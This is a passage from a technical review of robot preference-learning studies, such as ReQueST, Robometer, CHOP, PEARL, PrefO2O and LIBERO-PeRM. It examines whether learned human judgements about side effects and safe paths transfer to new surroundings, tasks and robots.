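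Properties can also introduce a spurious cue. Jain and colleagues give the example of a laptop, which counts as both fragile and electronic, and a glass table, which is only fragile. A single correction involving the laptop changes the weights for "liquid over electronic" and "liquid over fragile" by the same amount, so the robot would also avoid carrying water over the glass table, which water would not harm. Corrections in a scene with a glass table could separate the two weights. Water would damage a photo album, but the album is neither fragile nor electronic, so the robot would have no reason to keep water away from it.

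For the tests, experts rated 1,300 checkout paths and 2,100 household paths from 1 to 5. The main measure compares the ratings of the model's top three paths with those of the best three available, giving more weight to higher-ranked paths. A perfect list scores 1. Hand-written preferences averaged 0.44 over the household tasks. If the best three paths were all rated 5, a score of 0.44 would mean that the three paths ranked highest had a weighted average rating of 2.2.

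Jain and colleagues then changed the carried object, the surroundings, or both. In all three cases, a model trained on similar tasks initially ranked the new paths better than a model with no earlier training. Changing both was the hardest case. With more feedback, the two models came to perform equally well, so the earlier training helped only at first. That early advantage still matters if the robot's first mistake in a new kitchen could ruin a laptop.

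This transfer test is rare in covering physical risks such as spilling water on electronics, although it measured the ranking of paths and not how much the robot spilled. As in PlanIt, the researchers supplied the scene description, including each object's properties.

### Asking about dangers that nobody has recorded

ReQueST, a method from 2019, makes up for accidents missing from the recordings by asking the judge about imagined ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first train a network on recordings to predict how the surroundings respond to actions. The program then uses this network to invent attempts of four kinds:

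- attempts on which several reward models disagree
- attempts with the highest predicted reward
- attempts with the lowest predicted reward
- attempts unlike those already labelled

The high-scoring attempts can expose mistakes before a robot acts on them, such as a high score for pushing the vase slowly to the table's edge. A setting controls how realistic the attempts must be. If it is too low, the judge may see scenes that make no sense, and if it is too high, the program can't show anything unusual.

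The judge marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of classifiers learns to predict these labels. The reward for a step is

reward = P(good) × R_good + P(neutral) × R_neutral + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe

where P is the predicted probability of each label. The designer fixes the three values of R, so the labels show what is unsafe but not how bad it is. Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons could also supply the rewards, but they did not use them in their experiments.

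The transfer test used a simple two-dimensional world, with a program acting as the judge. The goal was near the lower left corner and a trap was near the upper right. During training, the agent started beside the goal and rarely went near the trap. In the test, it started in the trap's corner and had to find a way around it.

Agents whose labels came only from attempts in the training world never succeeded in the test. Their reward models had no information about the trap and wrongly extrapolated that moving up and to the right, past the goal, was good. With ReQueST, the crash rate fell to zero. Charts in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a summary by Leike and Reddy (2019), show a success rate of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, so some attempts must have avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

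Only the agent's starting point changed between training and testing. The goal, the trap and the effects of the agent's actions stayed the same. This is like placing the mug robot on the other side of the same table. The test shows that labels about imagined danger can fill a gap in the recordings, but not that the reward would work in a different kitchen.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later replaced the simulated judge with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena. In one version it could fall off the edge, and in another it could bump into blocks it was supposed to leave alone. The contractors watched imagined clips and, instead of choosing labels, drew a curve rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. Their instructions were to draw negative values when the agent was near the edge or the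 blocks.

In the version with the edge, the agent caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and it ate two of the three apples on average. Removing every recording with a fall from the data didn't significantly change how safely the agent behaved afterwards. People could mark the edge as dangerous without the program having seen what happens beyond it. A household robot might similarly learn to keep a vase away from the table's edge without any recording of a vase falling.

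The 700 curves took ten hours of human work, but the recordings needed to simulate a small arena took another 160 hours. A kitchen, with doors, liquids and breakable objects, would probably need far more recordings. Rahtz and colleagues randomised the apples' positions and the colours of the walls and floor, but they trained separate reward models for each version of the arena, so they did not test transfer between versions.

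### A million recordings, judged on progress

The studies described so far date from 2013 to 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. Newer reward models start from networks trained on huge collections of images and text, so they can recognise a jug without anyone listing its properties. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) took a vision-language model with about four billion parameters and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, including many failures.

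The model, Robometer, learns to estimate progress in each frame and to pick the better of two videos. Liang and colleagues did not ask people for new comparisons. A program constructed the pairs using three rules:

- For the same task, a success beats a failure, and more progress beats less.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of another task.
- A video played forwards beats a version that runs partly or wholly backwards.

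The test of the model in new surroundings used 976 newly collected recordings from three institutions. They covered six scenes that were not in the training data, with varied camera angles and some robots the model had not encountered. The test measured how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

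Robometer scored 0.64 in the paper's table (the text gives 0.66), compared with 0.50 for the best earlier model. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean it ordered 82 per cent of the pairs correctly. Comparisons contributed much of this score. A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31, adding comparisons raised that to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

Robometer's scores also worked as a reward for training a policy on a real robot arm. They raised the policy's success rate on one task from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes. The earlier reward model reached 55 per cent. This is strong evidence that a learned measure of progress can transfer to new scenes.

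Task progress is different from side effects. Unless a broken vase counts as failure, these rules rank delivering the mug and breaking the vase above leaving both alone, just as a success-only objective would. More recordings labelled this way would only make the model more confident in that ranking.

Some accidents lower the score because they interfere with the task. In one example, the estimate of progress falls sharply when the robot drops a marker on the way to a pen holder. Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on 100 recordings from unfamiliar scenes. Seventy showed failures, half of them irreversible, such as drops and spills. Robometer did better than the other methods on average, but the test doesn't include successful attempts that also damaged something, which is where a side-effect score would matter most.

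The paper also reports that, in the robot arm experiment, the improved policy learned to avoid colliding with things or moving the wrong object. It does not give separate counts for these errors, and avoiding them probably helped the robot complete the task anyway.

Robometer can also miss brief or invisible events. It compares two videos using eight frames from each, or about one frame every three seconds for a 20-second attempt, so a knife could pass someone's shoulder between frames. The model receives no force measurements either. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train it to predict safety-critical states, and they suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels. Those labels could come partly from judgements on a named criterion such as damage, like those Torne and colleagues collected.

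### Human judgements of risk on real robots

Navigation studies offer more direct evidence about risk because their judges looked for danger. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of robots that people steered around a university campus. Annotators answered yes-or-no questions about the camera footage, such as whether the robot could turn left, could speed up, or was in danger. They covered about 107,000 frames from 25 recordings, although they could carry an answer forward until the scene changed. Another 116 recordings, mostly ones that stopped just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour, added about 33,000 frames.

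A formula ranked the possible movements using people's answers; people did not rank the movements directly. The researchers then fitted a reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the best option is picked first, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking the highest-scoring option first is 67 per cent, and the chance of then picking the second-highest is 73 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 49 per cent chance of that order.

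HALO used its reward model to train a policy and guide a conventional path planner, then tested both on a real wheeled robot in places outside the training data. Compared with other camera-based methods, HALO raised the success rate by at least 33.3 per cent, shortened paths by 12.9 per cent, and reduced their deviation from human paths by 26.6 per cent. This supports reusing a reward based on human judgements in new places. But the competing methods differed from HALO in more than their use of human answers, so the gains don't isolate the effect of those answers. Success and path shape are also indirect measures of how much risk the robot took.

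*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare paths directly. Each of 187,920 camera images from the campus recordings was paired with four possible paths: the one the robot had taken, two rotated copies of it, and one from an annotator, who clicked where the robot should go or indicated that it should stop. The six pairs per image give about 1.13 million comparisons in total. Eight annotators supplied the preferences, and none judged a scene for which they had suggested a path. They were asked to choose the safer or more appropriate path, considering obstacles, the risk of collision and the goal.

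For each image, CHOP selects the path that won the most comparisons and trains an existing navigation policy to imitate it, without a reward model. The researchers applied this to three policies, OmniVLA, ViNT and GNM. They first tested the policies on images held back from training, counting a near-collision whenever a predicted path came closer to an obstacle than the width of the robot. Then they ran the policies on a real four-legged robot in three indoor spaces with people walking towards it. The table shows results before and after training on the preferences, with the real-robot figures averaged over the three spaces.

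| Policy | Near-collisions in recordings | Success on real robot | Collisions per run on real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 2,453 → 897 | 27% → 73% | 0.73 → 0.07 |
| ViNT | 5,192 → 3,848 | 13% → 7% | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| GNM | 5,529 → 2,219 | 20% → 53% | 1.20 → 0.55 |

Near-collisions fell by 50 per cent on average. On the real robot, OmniVLA and GNM improved greatly, but ViNT collided slightly more often and succeeded less, even though its near-collisions had fallen by 26 per cent in predictions on recordings. Such predictions are therefore not enough to judge a policy. Seneviratne and colleagues suggest that ViNT was already too weak in these spaces for better preferences to help much. The success rates in each space are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests about five runs per policy, so individual results are uncertain.

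The collision count includes cases where someone stepped in to prevent contact, so it measures some risks as well as actual harm. In the narrower spaces, robots using the trained policies sometimes stopped and waited for people to pass. The original recordings contain very few stops, but annotators often chose stopping when a scene was crowded or unclear. The robots therefore seem to have learned a cautious behaviour from the preferences that they would not have learned by imitating the original drivers.

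The experiment compared policies with and without the extra training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the preferences and how much from more practice on campus images. Training the same policies for equally long on the original paths would separate these two effects.

### Which changes of surroundings did the studies test?

| Study | What was new in the test | Source of the training judgements | Main measure |
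|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (2014) | Room, furniture and people's positions | Online ratings | Order of recorded routes |
| Jain and colleagues (2016) | Carried object, surroundings or both | Improvements to paths | Order of planned paths |
| Reddy and colleagues (2019) | Starting point | Simulated labels | Success and crashes |
| Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) | Place and robot | Human yes-or-no answers | Success and path shape |
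| Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) | Indoor space and people's movements | Human comparisons | Collisions and success |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | Scene, camera angle and sometimes robot | Automatic comparisons | Progress and success |

The evidence is stronger for new layouts than for new objects. Preferences about keeping clear of people and obstacles carried over to new rooms in simulation and, for two of CHOP's three policies, to real indoor spaces. The 2016 study tested new objects using properties that researchers had supplied. Robometer handled unfamiliar scenes without supplied properties, but it scored progress instead of damage.

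A change of owner is harder to detect than a change of room. A camera can show that the new kitchen has a glass jug, but not that the jug was a wedding present. PlanIt's users judged imaginary rooms in which they owned nothing, and CHOP's annotators judged what looked safe. Opinions about safety may vary less between people than how much they value a jug. A robot could be generally careful with glass in the new kitchen, but its owner would still have to tell it which glass matters most.

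## Do learned preferences carry over to new tasks and other robots?

The mug robot has the same job in a new kitchen. If the owner asks it to fetch a newspaper instead, its goal changes as well, and her answers about mugs don't show what a good newspaper delivery looks like. But she still dislikes broken vases, so asking her everything again would waste much of what she has already told the robot.

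An engineer could reuse her answers in three forms. The fitted scores, such as the penalty of 2.94 for a broken vase, could be added to the reward for the new task. The labels could be copied across if a program can work out which newspaper attempts resemble which mug attempts. Or the engineer could put the preference into words, such as "keep well away from the vase", and train a policy to follow the same words in any task.

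### Scores from a short practice task

A score can carry over only if it applies to something that both tasks have in common. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021) tested transfer in assembly work, where a robot assistant can fetch the right tool early if it can predict a worker's next step. Workers do the steps in different orders, and recording each worker doing every full job would take a long time. The researchers designed a short task of six steps, such as screwing in bolts and threading wire through spacers, and used each person's behaviour on it to predict how that person would assemble a model aeroplane in 17 steps.

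Nineteen graduate students did both tasks in the order they preferred. They also rated the physical and mental effort of every action. The program described each action with six features. Two recorded whether it used the same part or the same tool as the action before. The other four combined effort with timing, using one pair of features for physical effort and one for mental effort:

late effort = p × effort

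early effort = (1 − p) × effort

Here p is the share of the task already done. Someone who saves hard work for the end gets a high weight on late effort. Because p is a fraction, the same weight applies whether the task has 6 steps or 17.

The program found the weights that best explained each person's order in the short task. It then kept those weights fixed and calculated which order would score highest for the aeroplane. This predicted 86.6 per cent of people's next actions, compared with 54.3 per cent for choosing actions at random and 82.8 per cent for planning with random weights. Of the 32-point gain over random choice, 28.5 points came from describing the task with these features, whatever their weights. Using each person's own weights added less than four points, though this was statistically significant. The weights were most clearly useful for the first action, which the program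 predicted correctly for 11 of the 19 people, whereas random choice would be right a third of the time.

Some preferences carried over well. One participant preferred to keep working on the same part and leave physically demanding actions until last, and the program predicted 15 of that person's 17 actions. Another did the mentally demanding actions first in both tasks.

The program made its two wrong predictions for the first participant because the last three actions of the short task happened to need more mental effort. It inferred that this person liked to save mental effort for the end, but the person was saving only physical effort.

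One wrong prediction for the other participant involved something closer to a side effect. The program predicted that this person would attach a propeller hub early because the step took a lot of mental effort, but the person left it until the end. Judging from participants' comments, Nemlekar and colleagues suspect the person worried that the propellers might break during the remaining work. The short task had no feature for the risk of breakage, so the program learned no weight for it that could carry over.

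The study used demonstrations of people's own work, not comparisons of a robot's attempts, and it measured predictions, but no robot acted on them. It is the only experiment in this section that checked transferred preferences against what the same people did in the new task.

### Copying labels between matched attempts

A label records a choice between two particular mug attempts, so a program must match mug attempts to newspaper attempts before it can apply the label to the newspaper task. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) used *Gromov–Wasserstein alignment*, which matches two sets of things by the distances within each set. The program only has to measure how far apart mug attempts are from each other, and likewise for newspaper attempts. This helps because it may have no sensible way to measure the distance between a mug attempt and a newspaper attempt.

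Suppose the recordings contain three mug attempts, P, Q and R, and three newspaper attempts, U, V and W.

| Mug attempts | Distance | Newspaper attempts at the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | W and V |
| Q and R | 4 | V and U |
| P and R | 5 | W and U |

The only matching that preserves all three distances pairs P with W, Q with V and R with U. If the judge preferred P to R, the program records W as preferred to U.

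Real recordings never match this neatly, so the program allows partial matches and minimises the total mismatch:

mismatch = Σ (d(i, i′) − d(j, j′))² × T_ij × T_i′j′

Here i and i′ are attempts at the old task, j and j′ are attempts at the new one, and d is the distance between two attempts at the same task. T_ij is the strength of the match between i and j, and each attempt has a fixed total strength to share among its matches. The program then gives every new pair a weighted average of the old labels:

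label(j, j′) = Σ label(i, i′) × T_ij × T_i′j′

Finally, it rescales these averages to run from 0 to 1 and rounds each to the nearer end.

The program matches two sets of attempts by comparing the distances within each set, not the quality of the attempts. If Q were 2.5 from both P and R, and V were 2.5 from both U and W, the program could match P with U just as well as with W. The wrong choice would reverse every copied label. Small accidents are also hard to match, because an attempt in which the gripper clips the vase may otherwise be almost identical to one in which it doesn't.

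Liu and colleagues tested ten pairs of simulated tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window. On average, 74.9 per cent of the copied labels matched those computed from the new task's programmed reward, so about a quarter were wrong. Agreement ranged from 63.2 to 87.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This error rate is high, given that Tien and colleagues got far worse policies when only about 3 per cent of labels were wrong.

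To cope with errors in the copied labels, the reward model gives each moment a distribution of scores, with a mean and a variance. Training fits both the means and scores drawn at random from these distributions to the labels, and an extra term in the training objective keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. When copied labels contradict each other, the model can give the score a larger variance, so one wrong label has less influence on the mean.

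| Labels used for the new task | Reward model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the new task's reward | Ordinary | 83.8% |
| Copied from another task | Ordinary | 71.2% |
| Copied from another task | With uncertainty | 78.1% |

Results varied widely between training runs. With labels copied from pressing a button to closing a door, the ordinary model averaged 59.6 per cent over five runs with a standard deviation of 49.1 points, so some runs must have learned the task while others failed almost completely. Allowing for uncertainty raised the average to 78.4 per cent and reduced the standard deviation to 29.5 points.

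A few labels from the new task also helped. On two of the three tasks in that test, the model with uncertainty did better with five of these labels and 95 copied ones than an ordinary model did with 100 correct labels.

None of these tasks scored side effects. The main text doesn't specify whether people or a program labelled the source tasks, but all the checks used programmed rewards. The method requires both tasks to use the same set of robot actions, which rules out many transfers between different robots.

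### Matching comparisons across tasks and robots

Raw recordings make a poor basis for distances because they include much that has nothing to do with the judge's choice, such as where the objects stood. Recordings from different robots may not even contain the same number of measurements. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, address both problems by matching labelled comparisons instead of whole attempts:

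1. People compare pairs of clips from each source task, giving 100 labels per task.
2. A network turns each clip into a short list of numbers. Every task has its own input layer, which copes with different joints and sensors, and all tasks share the other layers.
3. The program subtracts one clip's list from the other's. A second network compresses this difference. Its training encourages it to keep what predicts the judge's choice and to give all the source tasks similar averages and spreads.
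4. In the new task, the program pairs up clips of the policy's own attempts and matches these pairs to the labelled ones by Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. Each new pair gets the label that wins a weighted vote among its matches.
5. A reward model fitted to the source tasks adjusts to the copied labels while the policy trains on its scores.

PrefO2O therefore carries over scores as well as labels. It also gives less weight to copied labels that look unreliable:

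weight = (winning share of the vote) × exp(−error / average source error)

The error measures how badly the second network reconstructs the pair after compressing it. A larger error shows that the pair is less like the source pairs. A label with 80 per cent of the vote gets a weight of 0.29 if the error is average for the source tasks, but 0.11 if it is twice as large. The program mostly uses familiar pairs early in training and adds less familiar ones later.

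The tests covered seven simulated manipulation tasks and one walking task. Students and staff with some experience of robot manipulation labelled the source clips. For most target tasks, they made a total of 300 comparisons across three other tasks from the same simulator. PrefO2O learned faster and reached better results than both an upgraded version of PEARL and a method that uses GPT-4o to compare images. In some tasks, it even beat policies trained on the true reward.

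Wang and colleagues' comparisons don't quite establish their claim that PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained on real human feedback. The strong competing method that learned from preferences in the new task used labels computed from the programmed reward, not labels from people. It also had to learn a reward model from scratch, while PrefO2O started with one. The only competing method with human labels for the new task had 100 of them. It was designed for roughly ten thousand labels from ten source tasks and performed poorly with the few hundred available here.

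The researchers changed the robot by taking source tasks from one simulator and target tasks from another with a different robot body. PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. PEARL did much worse, even though the researchers padded its inputs with zeros to make the lengths match. Robometer's training on 21 types of robot had already made it plausible that a measure of progress could work across robot bodies. PrefO2O adds evidence that preferences learned from a few hundred human comparisons can too.

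Wang and colleagues then took policies trained in simulation and ran them on a real arm, with ten attempts per task. PrefO2O stacked one cube on another seven times and moved an object into a container six times. PEARL stacked the cubes twice and moved the object into the container once.

The method usually did worse with only one source task, and how much worse depended on which source task was used. The safeguards against unreliable labels mattered most for stacking and walking, where the source tasks contained little of the decisive behaviour. The sources for walking, for example, were standing and running. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about something absent from every source task remain an open problem. The propellers in the assembly study were a similar case.

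They also examined what the network had learned from the labels. The direction that separated preferred clips from rejected ones was most strongly associated with progress towards the object, less strongly with how direct the path was, and least with smoothness. Directness is the straight-line distance divided by the length of the path travelled. If the mug is 60 cm from the gripper and a vase stands in between, a straight path through the vase scores 1 and a careful 90 cm detour scores 0.67. A preference for direct paths that was learned where nothing fragile was in the way could therefore count against the detour.

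The people who labelled the clips may have cared about damage, but the experiments couldn't have detected this. The researchers measured success rates for manipulation and the programmed reward for walking, and they also checked copied labels against the programmed reward. This check would have counted a copied label as an error if it correctly favoured a slower attempt that spared a vase. A success rate also wouldn't show whether a penalty for braking too late, learned on one arm, suited another arm with better brakes.

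### Teaching a robot to recognise a named preference

A policy that has learned to obey "keep wide of the obstacle" on old tasks may need more training before it can do a new task. The demonstrations for the new task probably have no labels about obstacles, and adding them by hand would take time. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a recogniser to add them.

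The method starts with demonstrations of old tasks, each labelled with the robot's style of movement. A single network learns from these to produce the movement that matches an instruction such as "pick up the cup and place it on the plate" followed by "Preference: grasp low". It also learns to use three frames of a demonstration and the gripper's positions to answer questions such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high.

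The engineer then freezes the recogniser and runs it on the new task's demonstrations, adds its outputs to the demonstrations' instructions, and trains a copy of the policy on them. In use, the robot needs only this policy and a phrase from the user.

These labels describe styles, such as "grasp low" and "grasp high", without ranking them, whereas under the named criteria of Torne and colleagues, a more careful attempt ranks above a less careful one. In simulation, scripts produced each style on request, so the labels did not come from people's choices or a programmed reward.

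Hong and colleagues tested five preferences, each with two options. For each preference, they used eight source tasks and one new task with a different combination of objects. The baseline trained on the same labelled source demonstrations, but then used the new task's demonstrations without labels. The table shows the recogniser's accuracy and how often each policy followed the requested preference.

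| Preference | Recogniser accuracy | Followed, ordinary fine-tuning | Followed, with recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp low or high | 100% | 59% | 90% |
| Release low or high | 100% | 53% | 81% |
| Pass close to or wide of an obstacle | 92% | 57% | 75% |
| Grasp from the side or top | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Place in the centre or a corner | 90% | 67% | 83% |
| Average | 96.4% | 59.4% | 83.8% |

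The average gain was 24.4 points, and task success stayed about the same, at 88.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 89.2 per cent with the recogniser. The preference about obstacles was followed least often, and success in that task fell from 85 to 82 per cent.

A further test on two of the preferences showed why fine-tuning needs the labels. Before any training on the new tasks, the policy followed the placement preference 80 per cent of the time and the grasp-height preference 88 per cent, but it succeeded less often at the tasks. Fine-tuning it without labels reduced these rates to 52 and 50 per cent, about what a policy that ignored the request would get. Fine-tuning with the recogniser's labels gave 83 and 90 per cent. Correct labels for every demonstration would have given 98 and 96 per cent, so the recogniser's mistakes probably account for some of the remaining placement errors.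 They can't account for the grasp-height errors, because the recogniser made no mistakes on that preference.

The researchers also tested the policy on new types of task with a real robot arm. In one test, it learned to pass close to an obstacle or well clear of it while carrying things, then had to push a bowl around one. It followed the request in all 20 trials, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning. In the other test, it learned direct shots and bank shots in air hockey, then followed the requested strategy in 17 of 20 billiards trials, compared with 10 for fine-tuning.

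Of these studies, the bowl experiment comes closest to carrying a side-effect preference over to a new task on a real robot. But a user had to ask for the wide path each time. The robot had learned how to keep its distance, but not when an object needs it or how much delay the owner would accept. The simulated test also measured only how far the arm strayed from a straight line, with a threshold of about 15 cm, so it didn't record whether the arm hit anything or distinguish a vase from a sponge.

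The list of preferences is fixed in advance, and almost all the tests involved only one two-way choice at a time. In the one experiment that combined two choices, the policy followed both in 93.8 per cent of attempts, but all four combinations had appeared in training. The new demonstrations must also contain the requested behaviour. The phrase "keep wide" can't produce a wide path if nobody has shown the robot one in either the old or the new task.

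### How well do policies follow stated preferences?

Results are less encouraging for a larger set of named preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark with 37 preferences. Eight concern motion, such as moving slowly or keeping away from a wine bottle. Fourteen concern handling, such as picking up a mug by its handle, and 15 concern choices, such as a liking for dairy products.

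A program grades how well each attempt satisfied the preference as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and failed attempts count as 0. Of the six vision-language-action models tested, π0.5, a predecessor of π∗0.6, did best without any training on preferences. It completed 97.5 per cent of the tasks with motion preferences and all of those with handling preferences, but its average satisfaction was only 24.4 and 25.0 per cent respectively. Those are the averages it would have had if every completed attempt had earned ¼. Under a success-only objective, this policy would therefore score almost perfectly even though it largely ignored the user's requests. The test didn't include π0.7, a newer model trained on instructions that describe how to do a task, so the newest policies may do better.

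The researchers then trained π0.5 on demonstrations with stated preferences and tested it again in familiar layouts and in new layouts with the same tasks and preferences.

| Condition | Satisfaction, motion | Satisfaction, handling |
|---|---|---|
| No training on preferences | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained, familiar layouts | 85.4% | 76.7% |
| Trained, new layouts | 43.4% | 26.9% |

In the new layouts, the policy completed only 28.6 per cent of the tasks with handling preferences. It satisfied the preferences nearly as often, so when the robot completed a task, it usually handled the object as requested. Most of the drop therefore came from failing the task itself. Combining a new task with a new layout was harder still. Adding demonstrations from more layouts, or matched demonstrations with no preference, helped more than adding demonstrations from the same layouts. The matched demonstrations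 may have helped because they showed which movements belonged to the task and which to the preference.

The benchmark also tests requests that imply a preference without naming it. One prompt is to move a mug that has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, which implies that the robot should use the handle. A policy trained only on explicit preferences averaged 42.6 per cent satisfaction on such prompts, while one also trained on ordinary demonstrations reached 70.1 per cent. Similarly, an owner might mention that a vase belonged to her grandmother instead of listing what the robot must not do.

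Preferences can also conflict with the task, for example when the only route to the mug endangers the vase. In tests of such conflicts, the robot completed the task but violated the preference in 33.3 per cent of attempts, respected the preference but failed the task in 29.2 per cent, and failed at both in 37.5 per cent. The benchmark counts completing the task as correct, which would be the wrong rule when the damage is serious.

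Only one of the 37 entries is clearly about a possible side effect. It requires the robot to keep away from a wine bottle, a stove or another bowl, and Li and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. They chose the preferences themselves. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in a home, with an average of 8.35 out of 10, but neither the training nor the scoring used comparisons made by people.

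### How far do these studies test the 2016 proposal?

To test the learned impact regulariser that Amodei and colleagues proposed, researchers would have to learn what people mind in one task and measure damage or risk in another.

| Study | What carried over | Source of the judgements | Closest to a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemlekar and colleagues | Scores | People's demonstrations | Suspected worry about propellers, which the model missed |
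| Liu and colleagues | Labels | Programmed reward for the checks | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels and scores | Human comparisons | None measured |
| Hong and colleagues | Words | Demonstrations in set styles | Distance from an obstacle |
| Li and colleagues | Words | Designers' rules | Keeping away from a bottle, stove or bowl |

None of the five studies learned a penalty for damage in one task and then counted damage in another. The assembly study measured something like target accuracy, one of the four tests of transfer described earlier. PEARL and PrefO2O trained new policies, but none of the studies describes asking people to compare the new policy's attempts.

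The results support part of the reasoning behind the proposal. Preferences about how to do a job, such as working on one part at a time or keeping well clear of an obstacle, sometimes carry over to a new goal, and PrefO2O shows that human comparisons can be worth reusing. But the proposal makes the stronger claim that preferences about side effects carry over better than goals do, and no experiment here compared the two. In PrefO2O, progress towards an object carried over most strongly, and that is closer to a goal than to a side effect.

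The propellers also suggest that, even if people dislike breaking things in every task, a model can learn how much they mind only if something in the source tasks could break. Hwang and colleagues' stated reasons, such as avoiding collisions, could help connect different kinds of damage, but in their test on a new task, a program supplied both the choices and the reasons. On this evidence, the 2016 proposal is still plausible but almost entirely untested.
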